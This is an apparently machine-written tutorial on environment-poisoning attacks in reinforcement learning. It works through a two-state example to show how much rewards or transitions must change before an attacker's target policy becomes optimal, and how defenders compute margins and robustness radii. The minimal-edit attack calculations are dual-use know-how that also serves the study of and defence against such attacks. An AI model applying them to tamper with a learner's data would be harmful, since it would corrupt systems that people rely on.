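# How much must rewards or dynamics change before another policy becomes optimal? Attack cost and optimality margin in reinforcement learning

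## The decision model, the planner and the attacker

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program called the learner repeatedly takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation. It searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. The best policy depends on the rewards and on how the environment responds to each action, and the learner often gets both from a simulator or a log of past decisions. Someone with access to that source can edit it before the learner starts, which may make a different policy the best one.

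In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2021) treat the attack as an optimization problem. The attacker chooses the policy the learner should end up with, then searches for the smallest change to rewards and dynamics that makes it optimal. Broadly, the worse that policy initially performs relative to other policies, the larger the change must be.

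### States, actions and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s, the probability P(s′|s,a) that this action leads to state s′, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. A start distribution d₀ gives the probability of beginning in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

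*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses an MDP small enough to solve by hand. It has two states, A and B, and two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 1 and leaves the learner in its current state. "Move" gives a reward of 0 and takes the learner to the other state. The discount factor is 0.9.

A deterministic policy π assigns one action to each state, so this MDP has 2 × 2 = 4 of them. Policies can also randomize or depend on the whole history, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* proves that a single deterministic policy, based only on the current state, does at least as well as any of those from every starting state. An attacker can therefore concentrate on deterministic policies, though 20 states with 5 actions each still give 5²⁰ of them, about 95 trillion.

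The state value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from following π, starting in s. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the same sum when the learner first takes action a, which need not be the policy's own choice, and follows π from then on. One equation ties them together:

Q^π(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′), with V^π(s) = Q^π(s, π(s)).

A policy is optimal from every state exactly when no action anywhere has a higher action value than the policy's own.

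In the two-state example, staying forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from either state. No policy can do better, because no reward exceeds 1. Moving once and then staying forever is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. So under the policy "always stay", staying has action value 10 and moving has action value 9 in both states. The difference is the reward of 1 that the learner gives up by moving, since staying from then on is worth the same in either state.

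### Occupancy and score

State values give a list of numbers for each policy. For comparing policies it is handier to have one number, and the occupancy measure supplies it. Occupancy is the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair:

d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The score ρ^π of a policy is its expected discounted return from the start distribution, multiplied by the same factor. The expected reward at step t is the sum over all pairs of Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) × R(s,a). Put that into the return, swap the order of the two sums, and the score becomes a dot product:

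ρ^π = Σ_s,a d^π(s,a) R(s,a) = d^π · R.

A score is thus a weighted average of rewards, with the occupancy as weights. A deterministic policy has zero occupancy on every action it does not choose, so it is enough to know μ(s), the share of time in each state. Rakhsha and colleagues obtain it from a balance equation:

μ(s) = (1 − γ) d₀(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s|s′,π(s′)) μ(s′).

Scoring a policy in the example requires a start distribution, so we let the learner start in A or B with equal probability. Under the policy "stay in A, move in B", the learner is in A after every step, wherever it starts, so μ(A) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95. Only time in A earns reward, and the score is 0.95. The values give the same score, since 10 from A and 9 from B average 9.5, and 9.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. The same calculation gives the scores of the other three policies.

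| Action in A, action in B | Value from A | Value from B | Share of time in A | Share of time in B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| stay, move | 10 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| move, stay | 9 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| move, move | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Because of the coin toss, every policy spends at least 0.05 of its time in each state, so a bad choice in either state lowers its score. If every run began in A, the first two policies would tie at a score of 1, because both would stay in A and never use their choices for B.

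The two kinds of tampering also affect the dot product differently. Editing the rewards doesn't change the occupancies, so scores change linearly with the edit. For example, raising the reward for staying in A by 0.1 increases the score of "always stay" by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and that of "stay in A, move in B" by 0.095. Editing the transition probabilities changes the occupancies, which makes the effect on scores harder to calculate.

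Rakhsha and colleagues subtract ρ^π/(1 − γ) from the usual action values so that the same equations also cover undiscounted problems, where the score is the long-run average reward. In the example, this makes staying and moving worth 0 and −1 instead of 10 and 9. The shift matters when comparing formulas, but it doesn't change the difference between the values of two actions under the same policy.

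### The planner

The victim in most of these calculations is an offline planner. It receives a complete MDP, does no exploration, and computes and adopts a deterministic policy with the highest possible score.

Value iteration is the simplest way to compute the optimal policy. It starts with every action value at zero, then repeatedly replaces each one with the action's reward plus γ times the expected value of the best action in the next state. In the example, the first sweep gives 1 for staying and 0 for moving, the second gives 1.9 and 0.9, and sweep k gives 10 × (1 − 0.9^k) for staying and exactly 1 less for moving. Getting within 0.01 of the true values takes 66 sweeps, though the ranking is right after the first. Policy iteration and linear programming are the standard alternatives. If one policy is strictly best, any exact method finds it, so an attacker doesn't need to know which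 method the planner uses.

Ma and colleagues study a victim that starts one stage earlier, with a batch of records that each list a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The learner first estimates a model from these records, using the average reward for each state-action pair and the observed frequencies of the transitions. It then plans on the estimated model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) calls this the model-based approach and notes one advantage, that the fitted model can be used for new tasks without returning to the data. This reuse also means that a tampered model can affect more than one task.

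For the two-state MDP, the batch holds four records, one for each state-action pair: staying in A for a reward of 1, moving from A to B for 0, and the same two from B. Because each pair has one record and there is no randomness, the estimated model equals the true one, and changing a reward in the batch is the same as changing it in the model. This no longer holds once each pair has many records.

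The planner is vulnerable because it uses its input as given, without checking who supplied the model or whether the rewards look odd. Learners that act while they learn, and planners that allow for tampering, pose different problems.

### The attacker

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Here, the attacker acts before planning begins. The attacker wants a target policy π† to be the only optimal one, by some margin, because a planner may choose another policy if the two are tied. The attacker can edit only rewards in the work of Ma and colleagues, and both rewards and transition probabilities in that of Rakhsha and colleagues. The attack cost increases with the size of the edits, under a measure that the analyst has to choose.

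The two papers make slightly different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Rakhsha and colleagues assume the attacker knows the complete original MDP but not the planner's algorithm or internal parameters. Ma and colleagues assume the attacker knows the original data and the learner's rules for turning data into a model, including which estimate the learner picks when several fit equally well.

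An attacker could plausibly know this much in some settings. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training on an untrusted simulator whose reward channel somebody can tamper with. Whoever built the simulator already has the model. For attacks on transitions, Rakhsha and colleagues mention inventory management, where market supply and demand drive the changes of state, and conversational agents, where the state is the conversation so far. In either case, an outsider could influence the transitions without changing the rewards.

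Full knowledge is also the cautious assumption when assessing a system. A less informed attacker needs an edit at least as large as a fully informed one does to get the same result, so if the fully informed attacker needs a large edit, every attacker does. When a small edit would be enough, the system may still be safe in practice, but only as long as the attacker lacks the information to find it.

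### From teaching to poisoning

Work on this question began with benevolent aims. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) gives the examples of a teacher handing out gold stars, a firm offering discounts, and parents who want their child to come straight home from school without stopping at the park. Each can add rewards to another agent's decision problem but cannot dictate its actions. The model allows no punishments and caps the expected total of added rewards. It also assumes that the agent plans around the current incentives and ignores how its behaviour might affect future ones.

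They found that the difficulty depends on whether the target is fixed. If the interested party only wants the best behaviour it can induce within its budget, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance efficiently. The proof encodes the knapsack problem by turning each item's weight into the incentive needed to make the agent pick it up. If the party names one policy in advance, a linear program can find the cheapest incentives, as *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), a workshop paper from the same summer, showed. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) developed this fixed-target version further, including the case where the agent's own rewards are unknown.

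The workshop paper already contains much of what later work developed. It requires the target policy to be optimal with a little slack, and it connects that slack to how far the rewards can shift before the optimal policy changes. It also proposes altering transitions as well as rewards. A footnote uses a two-state stay-or-move MDP to show the problem with attaching rewards to states alone. Staying in A beats moving only if A is worth more than B, and staying in B beats moving only if B is worth more than A. These conditions cannot both hold, so no state-only reward makes "always stay" the sole optimal policy, though rewards on state-action pairs can.

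In 2019, Ma and colleagues framed the question as a security problem in which the attacker targets a batch of data. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues added attacks on the transition dynamics in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), for learners that maximize average reward. Their 2021 journal version also covers discounted rewards and lets the attacker change rewards and dynamics together. Later work, surveyed in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), extends to several learners at once and to training distributed over many machines. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues instead ask which environments make low-cost attacks impossible.

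Regardless of motive, teaching and attacking are the same optimization problem, which is to find the smallest change that makes a chosen policy optimal. The permitted changes differ. A parent in the 2008 model may only add rewards, while an attacker may also reduce them. The two also differ in whether the agent receives the promised rewards. A child who comes home for extra television gets it, but a planner misled by false rewards for moving between A and B receives the true rewards, which are zero.

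Reward shaping, an older technique, also edits rewards, but it aims to speed up learning without changing the optimal policy. Ma and colleagues tried it on the two-state data. Shaping lowered all four rewards by 1, to 0 for staying and −1 for moving, and staying remained optimal by the same difference of 1. Lowering the two rewards for staying by 1 and raising the two for moving by 1 would change every entry by the same amount but make moving optimal, so the size of the changes alone does not distinguish an attack from a harmless edit.

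### Attacks on a finished policy

All of this tampering happens before the policy exists. Other attacks leave the policy unchanged and alter what it observes. In an example from Ma and colleagues, an attacker changes some pixels in the video game Pong, and the program playing it misidentifies the state and moves the paddle down instead of up. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes observation attacks as small, bounded noise on pixels or other state features, and distinguishes them from attacks that change the dynamics while the agent is running.

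A policy that resists one kind of attack may not resist the other. Suppose an attacker can swap the labels in the two-state example, so that a learner in A sees B and a learner in B sees A. The swap doesn't affect "always stay", because that policy picks the same action for either label. But an attacker who edits the rewards before planning can make another policy optimal, and how large the edit must be depends on how far "always stay" is ahead of the other three policies.

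## Deciding what counts as a successful attack and what it costs

The smallest change that makes another policy optimal depends on which policy must become optimal, by what margin, and how the change is measured. In the two-state MDP, reasonable choices give values from 0.05 to more than 4.

### Choosing the goal

An untargeted attack on "always stay" succeeds as soon as any other policy scores higher. The policy that needs the smallest change is a neighbour such as "stay in A, move in B". Suppose the attacker adds 0.05 to the rewards for staying in A and moving from B, and subtracts 0.05 from the reward for staying in B. From B, staying is then worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and moving is worth 0.05 + 0.9 × 10.5 = 9.5, a tie. Changing each of these three rewards by more than 0.05 makes "always stay" suboptimal. "Always move" starts with a score of 0, and making it optimal takes a change of more than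 0.5 per entry.

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who can change each reward by only a limited amount, and derived thresholds below which the attack must fail. The threshold for dislodging the optimal policy depends on the state where the best action leads by the least, while the threshold for installing a target policy depends on the state where the target's action trails by the most. In an MDP with one close decision and many clear ones, it may therefore be easy to dislodge the optimal policy but hard to install a chosen target.

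An attacker may also accept any of several policies. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker list the acceptable actions for each state, and accept every action in states the attacker doesn't care about. If every other state has exactly one acceptable action, the action values that achieve the goal form a convex set, which makes the search easier. The set is no longer convex when a state has two acceptable actions out of three. For example, if the first two actions are acceptable, action values of (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1) both succeed, but their average, (1, 1, 1), ties the acceptable actions with the unacceptable one.

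This flexibility can make the lowest-cost attack much harder to find. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) considered a designer who changes rewards so that a learner avoids forbidden actions. They proved that it is NP-hard to find the lowest-cost change, or even one whose cost is within a factor of roughly the square root of the number of state-action pairs of the minimum. This difficulty disappears if actions don't affect transitions, because the designer can then treat each state separately. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues can test a whole set of target policies in one calculation, but only if all of them visit the same states. Otherwise the analyst has to test them one by one.

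The attack goal should also cover what the learner does in states the target policy never visits. When every run starts in A, for example, "always stay" and "stay in A, move in B" earn the same score however the rewards are changed. Banihashem and colleagues count both as successes. Rakhsha and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every policy visits every state. An attacker who only wants to reduce the learner's return, whatever policy the learner adopts, has a different problem to solve.

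### Why the target has to win by a margin

Suppose the attacker lowers both rewards for staying by x and raises both rewards for moving by x. Always moving is then worth 10x from either state. Staying once and moving from then on is worth (1 − x) + 0.9 × 10x = 1 + 8x. Always moving is better if x is greater than 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all four rewards equal 0.5 and all policies tie, so the planner could return any of them.

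This means there is no smallest successful change. Changes of 0.51, 0.501 and 0.5001 all succeed, and the attacker can get as close to 0.5 as they like without reaching it. Ma and colleagues point out that a strict inequality produces an open set, on which a minimum may not exist, so they require the target to lead by at least a fixed positive amount. If moving must beat staying by g, then 10x − (1 + 8x) ≥ g, and the smallest change of this form is x = (1 + g)/2. This is g/2 more per entry than the limit of 0.5, and choosing a smaller g reduces this excess toward zero.

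A larger margin is useful when the planner is imprecise. In the model of Banihashem and colleagues, the learner may adopt any policy that scores less than ε below the best one. To be certain that the learner adopts the target policy, an attacker has to make every unwanted policy score at least ε below it.

### Score margins and action gaps

Rakhsha and colleagues measure the lead with a score margin. A policy π is ε-robust optimal if ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π′) + ε for every other deterministic policy π′. Ma and colleagues use an action gap, which requires Q(s,π(s)) ≥ Q(s,a) + g for every state s and every other action a. They write ε for g, so the symbol has different meanings in the two papers.

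Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, define the action gap at a state as the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. They argue that a wider gap makes errors in the estimated values less likely to lead the learner to the wrong action. The action gap of a policy is the smallest gap over all states.

The two measures are closely related. Let π′ be the neighbour of π that takes action a in state s, and let μ′ be its occupancy. V and Q are the values under π. Average the difference V(x) − Q(x,π′(x)) over the states x that π′ visits. The difference is zero everywhere except at s, because the policies agree everywhere else, so the average is μ′(s)·(V(s) − Q(s,a)). Writing out Q and using the balance equation for μ′ gives the same average in another form:

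Σ_x μ′(x)[V(x) − Q(x,π′(x))]
= Σ_x V(x)[μ′(x) − γ Σ_y P(x|y,π′(y)) μ′(y)] − ρ(π′)
= (1 − γ) Σ_x d₀(x)V(x) − ρ(π′)
= ρ(π) − ρ(π′).

Therefore:

ρ(π) − ρ(π′) = μ′(s) · (V(s) − Q(s,a)).

This formula uses the neighbour's occupancy. "Always stay" has an action gap of 1 in state B, and the neighbour that moves from B spends 0.05 of its time there. The score difference is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, which matches the scores of 1.00 and 0.95. Using the occupancy of "always stay" in B, which is 0.5, would give a difference ten times too large.

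The neighbour's occupancy matters because Q(s,a) gives the value of deviating once, while the neighbour deviates every time it reaches s. Bellemare and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that can eat cake for an immediate reward, at a 50% risk of getting permanently stuck in a bad state. If eating once lowers the learner's value by 1, always eating lowers it by 1/(1 − γ/2), or about 1.8 when γ is 0.9.

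A rarely visited state can have a large action gap and a tiny score margin. If 99% of runs start in A, the neighbour that moves from B spends only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of its time in B. The action gap of "always stay" is still 1, but its score margin falls from 0.05 to 0.001. Making another policy optimal by editing rewards is no easier, because the edit still has to close a gap of 1 in state B, which takes 0.05 per entry.

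Conversely, to give the target a score margin of ε, the attacker needs an action gap of at least ε/μ′(s) in every state s. At a state with μ′(s) = 0.001, a score margin of 0.01 requires an action gap of 10. The attacker only needs to check this for the target's neighbours, because the closest rival to an optimal policy is always a neighbour.

### The margin before and after the attack

Ma and colleagues computed an attack on the two-state data with "always move" as the target and a required action gap of g = 1. The formula x = (1 + g)/2 gives a change of 1 per entry, so the rewards for staying fall to 0 and the rewards for moving rise to 1. Half of that change cancels the original advantage of staying, and the rest creates the new advantage of moving.

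The original margin is the defender's policy's margin in the true model, and a larger one generally raises the attack cost. The attacker chooses the imposed margin, which is the target policy's margin in the altered model. A larger imposed margin also raises the attack cost, but it does not measure how well the original policy was protected.

A large margin is no evidence that a model is genuine, because an auditor who has only the altered data will calculate the margin that the attack imposed. In the example, "always move" has an action gap of 1 in the altered model, the same as "always stay" had in the true one. Its score margin is even larger, at 0.95 compared with 0.05 for "always stay", because a neighbouring policy that wrongly stays in one state spends 95% of its time there earning nothing and so scores only 0.05.

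*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) uses separate symbols for the margin the attacker imposes and the largest margin the defender thinks plausible. In one example, the attacker imposes a score margin of 0.1 and the defender allows for anything up to 0.2. Neither number is the margin of the original optimal policy, which the defender cannot observe directly.

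### Measuring the change

Rakhsha and colleagues combine changes to rewards and transition probabilities in a single cost. Writing R̂ and P̂ for the altered rewards and probabilities, it is:

Cost = ( Σ_s,a [ C_r |R̂(s,a) − R(s,a)| + C_p Σ_s′ |P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)| ]^p )^(1/p).

The bracket gives the cost for one state-action pair. C_r is the cost of changing a reward by 1, and C_p is the cost of changing the transition probabilities by a total of 1. The exponent p determines how the costs of different pairs combine. With p = 1 (the L1 norm), they add up. With p = 2 (the L2 norm), the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. As p goes to infinity, the total approaches the largest cost of any single pair (the maximum norm).

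In their experiments, Rakhsha and colleagues set C_r = 3 and C_p = 1 and used the maximum norm. Changing a reward by 0.1 then costs 0.3. Shifting a probability of 0.15 from one next state to another also costs 0.3, because one entry falls by 0.15 and another rises by the same amount. Together, the two edits cost 0.6 if they affect the same state-action pair and 0.3 if they affect different pairs. Letting C_p go to infinity limits the attacker to changing rewards, and letting C_r go to infinity limits them to changing transitions.

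The choice of norm affects which attack looks cheapest. Each of the following reward edits installs "always move" with an action gap of 1, taking C_r = 1:

| Edit | Entries changed | L1 cost | L2 cost | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower both rewards for staying by 1, raise both for moving by 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Lower both rewards for staying by 2 | 2 | 4.00 | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| Raise the reward for moving from A by 4.22 | 1 | 4.22 | 4.22 | 4.22 |

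The maximum norm suits a defender who compares each entry with a reference value and flags any large discrepancy. It is also the usual choice for offline planners. The L1 norm makes sense when every unit of change adds to the attack cost, and for learners still in training, where that cost accumulates over time. The L2 norm discourages large individual changes. For reward attacks it also gives a single optimal solution, which Banihashem and colleagues use in their defence.

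L1 attacks also tend to change few entries. Ma and colleagues attacked a learner in a small grid world to make it take a different route to the goal. The optimal L2 attack changed rewards along both routes, with an attack cost of 2.64. The optimal L1 attack added 3.27 to a single reward, the one for the action "go up" at the goal. The learner could then collect that reward forever, so it took the shorter route to get there sooner, despite the penalties on the way. Someone checking for many small changes could miss a single large one like this.

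### Which entries the attacker may change

A non-target-only attack can change rewards and transitions only for actions the target policy does not take. If the target is "always move", the attacker can only lower the rewards for staying, as in the second row of the table. The maximum cost rises from 1 to 2, while the L1 cost stays at 4.

Limits on the reward values can matter more. If all rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the first edit in the table is still possible, but it uses the whole range, so no attack can give "always move" an action gap above 1. If the attacker can also change only the rewards of non-target actions, the attack becomes impossible. Moving earns 0 and staying cannot earn less than 0, so the attacker can achieve at best a tie. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an attack that keeps rewards within this range,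 but its attacker also replaces the learner's actions.

For attacks on transitions, Rakhsha and colleagues require the altered model to keep at least a fraction κ (δ in their notation) of every original transition probability. They set this fraction to 0.0001 in their experiments. The limit prevents the attacker from removing a possible transition altogether, which could make part of the state space unreachable.

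### Comparing costs across problems

Counting rewards in cents instead of dollars multiplies them all by 100 but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. However, the score margin of "always stay" rises from 0.05 to 5, and so does the change per entry needed to make another policy optimal. An analyst must divide both numbers by some measure of the reward scale before comparing them with results from another problem.

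The raw distance between two reward functions doesn't measure how differently they rank policies. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that a reward function and a positive multiple of it rank all policies identically, however far apart they are. A very small reward function and its negative can be close together but rank policies in opposite order.

Attack cost can be measured relative to the norm of the original rewards. Ma and colleagues compare their grid-world cost of 2.64 with an original L2 norm of 21.61, a ratio of 12%. For the L1 attack on the same task, the figures are 3.27 and 105, or 3%. However, this ratio depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. In the two-state data, the original L2 norm is 1.41, so an attack with a cost of 2 has a ratio of 1.41. Adding 5 to every reward leaves the policies' ranking and the attack unchanged, but raises the norm to 11.05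 and cuts the ratio to 0.18.

The difference between the highest and lowest reward avoids that problem, but reward shaping can change it. In the two-state MDP, shaping can change the rewards to 0 for staying and −10 for moving in A, and to 1 for staying and 9 for moving in B. The difference between the highest and lowest reward then grows from 1 to 19, although every policy's score falls by the same 0.5. The difference between the best and worst policies' scores is therefore a better scale. It remains 1 here, and the change needed to make another policy optimal instead of "always stay" remains 5% of it.

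Transition probabilities have no such units, so joint attacks need one more adjustment. If the rewards grow by a factor of 100 and C_r stays the same, the cost of editing rewards also grows by a factor of 100, while the cost of editing transitions stays the same. The lowest-cost attack may then shift towards transitions only because the units changed. Dividing C_r by 100 and multiplying the required margin by 100 restores the original problem.

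## Computing a policy's margin and the reward change it withstands

A defender with a trusted model can calculate exactly how much the rewards must change before another policy becomes optimal. This only requires solving systems of linear equations, because the current policy needs to be compared only with its neighbours. The result is the cost of an untargeted attack that changes the rewards but not the transition probabilities. Making the agent adopt a policy of the attacker's choice costs at least as much, because the attacker must also replace the current policy.

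### Why checking the neighbours is enough

In a model with |S| states and |A| actions, a deterministic policy has |A|^|S| − 1 rivals, but only |S|(|A| − 1) of them are neighbours. With 20 states and 5 actions, that means checking 80 policies instead of about 95 trillion. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that this is enough, provided that every policy visits every state:

*A policy π is ε-robust optimal if and only if its score exceeds the score of each of its neighbours by at least ε.*

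One direction is immediate, because a policy that beats every rival by ε also beats its neighbours by ε. For the other direction, take ε > 0 and recall the identity behind the link between score margins and action gaps:

ρ(π) − ρ(π′) = Σ_x μ′(x) [V(x) − Q(x,π′(x))].

Here V and Q are values under π, and μ′ is the occupancy of π′. The identity holds for any two policies. Rakhsha and colleagues use it three times in their proof.

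1. If π′ is a neighbour that takes action a in state s, the sum has a single term, μ′(s)(V(s) − Q(s,a)). The score difference is positive, so V(s) is greater than Q(s,a). This is true for every state and every alternative action. For any other rival, the sum therefore has no negative terms and at least one positive term, so π beats every rival, though perhaps not yet by ε.
2. Take a rival that differs from π in k states, with k at least 2, and swap the roles of the two policies. The identity now uses the rival's values and the occupancy of π. Since π has the higher score, there must be a state where the action of π has a higher value than the rival's own action, under the rival's values. The two policies must differ in that state.
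3. Switch the rival to the action of π in that state. By the identity for neighbours, its score rises, and it now differs from π in only k − 1 states. Repeat until one difference is left. The result is a neighbour of π, which scores at least ε less than π. The original rival scored even less.

In the two-state example, "always move" is the only rival of "always stay" that is not a neighbour, and its score is 0. Switching either of its actions to "stay" raises the score to 0.95, and switching the other as well raises it to 1.

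The assumption that every state is visited matters when testing for plain optimality, with ε = 0. Suppose every run starts in A and the reward for staying in A is only 0.5. The policy "stay in A, move in B" scores 0.5. Its neighbour "always stay" also scores 0.5, because the learner never reaches B, and its other neighbour, "always move", scores 0. The policy therefore looks optimal when compared only with its neighbours, but "move in A, stay in B" scores 0.9. No single change helps because moving to B raises the score only if the learner then stays there. Comparing action values in every state avoids this mistake, since in B staying once and then following the policy is worth 5.05, compared with 4.5 for moving.

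### The calculation step by step

A defender who has the model and the policy can find both margins and the radius in four steps.

1. Solve the |S| equations V(s) = R(s,π(s)) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,π(s)) V(s′). For "always stay", both values are 10.
2. For each state and each action the policy does not take, compute the gap V(s) − Q(s,a). A negative gap means that the policy is not optimal, and the calculation ends there. Otherwise, the smallest gap is the action gap g. Both gaps are 1 in the example.
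3. For each neighbour, find μ′(s), its share of time in the state where it deviates, and multiply this by the gap. The smallest product is the score margin ε, which is 0.05 in the example.
4. Divide each neighbour's score difference by the size of the difference between its occupancy and that of π, measured in a norm explained below. The smallest ratio is the robustness radius.

The third step seems to require a new set of equations for every neighbour, but Rakhsha and colleagues derive a shortcut. Let T(x,s) be the discounted number of steps that π takes to get from x to s, where step i counts as γ^i and T(s,s) = 0. Then:

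μ′(s) = [1 − (1 − γ) Σ_x d₀(x) T(x,s)] / [1 + γ Σ_x P(x|s,a) T(x,s)].

The numerator is smaller when the learner takes longer to reach s for the first time, and the denominator is larger when it takes longer to return to s after deviating. The reach times depend on π and s but not on a, so one set of equations per state covers all the alternative actions there.

Under "always stay", a learner in A never reaches B, so T(A,B) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. For the neighbour that moves from B, the numerator is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 and the denominator is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the ratio is 0.05, as before.

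### The exact radius

With the transitions fixed, every score is a dot product of a fixed occupancy and the rewards. The condition that π scores at least as much as a neighbour π′ is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards:

(d^π − d^π′) · R ≥ 0.

Each inequality holds for the rewards on one side of a flat boundary. By the lemma, the rewards that satisfy all |S|(|A| − 1) inequalities are exactly those for which π is optimal. They form an unbounded polytope, since multiplying all the rewards by any positive number keeps them inside it.

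For "always stay", dividing each inequality by 0.05 gives:

10 R(A,stay) − R(A,move) − 9 R(B,stay) ≥ 0,
10 R(B,stay) − R(B,move) − 9 R(A,stay) ≥ 0.

If moving earns nothing and staying earns a positive reward, "always stay" is optimal as long as the smaller reward for staying is at least 90% of the larger.

The radius is the distance from the current rewards to the nearest boundary. Let Δ be the change in the rewards. A neighbour catches up with π when (d^π′ − d^π) · Δ equals the original score difference. By Hölder's inequality, a dot product is never greater than the norm of one vector times the dual norm of the other. The dual of the maximum norm is the L1 norm, the dual of the L1 norm is the maximum norm, and the L2 norm is its own dual. There is always a change Δ that reaches this limit, so:

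radius = min over neighbours π′ of [ρ(π) − ρ(π′)] / ‖d^π − d^π′‖_dual.

The vectors here list the state-action pairs in the order stay in A, move from A, stay in B, move from B. "Always stay" has occupancy (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), and the neighbour that moves from B has (0.95, 0, 0, 0.05). Subtracting the second from the first gives (−0.45, 0, 0.5, −0.05), and the score difference is 0.05. The other neighbour gives the same ratios by symmetry. The last four columns show the nearest rewards that create a tie.

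| Norm of the change | Dual norm of the occupancy difference | Radius | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1.000 | 0.050 | 1.050 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| L2 | 0.675 | 0.074 | 1.049 | 0 | 0.945 | 0.005 |
| L1 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 |

The last row is the easiest to check by hand. If staying in B earns 0.9, staying there forever is worth 9, and moving to A and staying there is also worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The smallest change under the L1 norm can be made by altering only the entry with the largest occupancy difference, while the smallest change under the maximum norm alters every entry that has any effect by the same amount.

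The start distribution affects the score margin but not the radius, because the score difference and the occupancy difference are both proportional to μ′(s), which cancels. A defender who needs only the radius can skip the third step and instead write each gap as a linear function of the rewards, then divide the gap by the dual norm of the coefficients. In the example, the coefficients 10, −9 and −1 have an L1 norm of 20, so dividing the gap of 1 by 20 gives 0.05.

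These coefficients also show which rewards most need protection. If the attacker can change only some rewards, the defender computes the norm using only the coefficients of those rewards. For example, if the defender can secure both rewards for staying, only the coefficient of −1 remains, and the radius rises from 0.05 to 1.

Limits on rewards can also help. If every reward must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker cannot raise the reward for staying in A. The attacker then has to lower the reward for staying in B and raise the reward for moving from B, each by x. The policies tie when 10(1 − x) − x − 9 = 0, which gives x = 1/11, or about 0.091.

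### Two quick guarantees

The margins alone give lower bounds on the radius in the maximum norm, without any need to compute occupancy differences.

**The radius is at least ε/2.** The entries of an occupancy measure are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the L1 difference between two occupancy measures is at most 2. Every ratio in the formula is therefore at least half its score difference.

**The radius is at least (1 − γ)g/2.** If no reward changes by more than η, no state or action value under π changes by more than η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ). The gap between two values then shrinks by at most 2η/(1 − γ), so all gaps stay positive as long as η is less than (1 − γ)g/2.

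Which guarantee is stronger depends on how often the neighbours visit the states where they deviate. The table compares the guarantees in three cases. The third is the altered model of Ma and colleagues, in which staying earns 0 and moving earns 1.

| Policy and model | Action gap g | Score margin ε | ε/2 | (1 − γ)g/2 | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always stay", original rewards, start in A or B equally likely | 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
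| "Always stay", original rewards, 99% of runs start in A | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "Always move", altered rewards, start in A or B equally likely | 1 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Both guarantees always hold, so a defender can use the larger one. The second guarantee equals the exact radius for "always stay". From B, this policy collects only the reward for staying in B. A learner that moves to A instead collects the reward for moving once, and then the reward for staying in A at every later step. Since the two paths share no rewards, an attacker can lower every reward on the first path and raise every reward on the second, which changes each path's value by the full η/(1 − γ).

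In the third case, the paths overlap. A learner that stays in A once and then follows "always move" soon collects the same rewards as one that moved from the start, but one step later. Most of the change cancels out, so the second guarantee is ten times too low.

Under the second guarantee, the radius depends on the discount factor as well as the action gap. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 in the original model, staying is worth 100 and moving 99, so the action gap is still 1. But the radius falls from 0.05 to 0.005, because a small change in a reward that the learner collects repeatedly adds up over a longer period.

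### Earlier work on sensitivity

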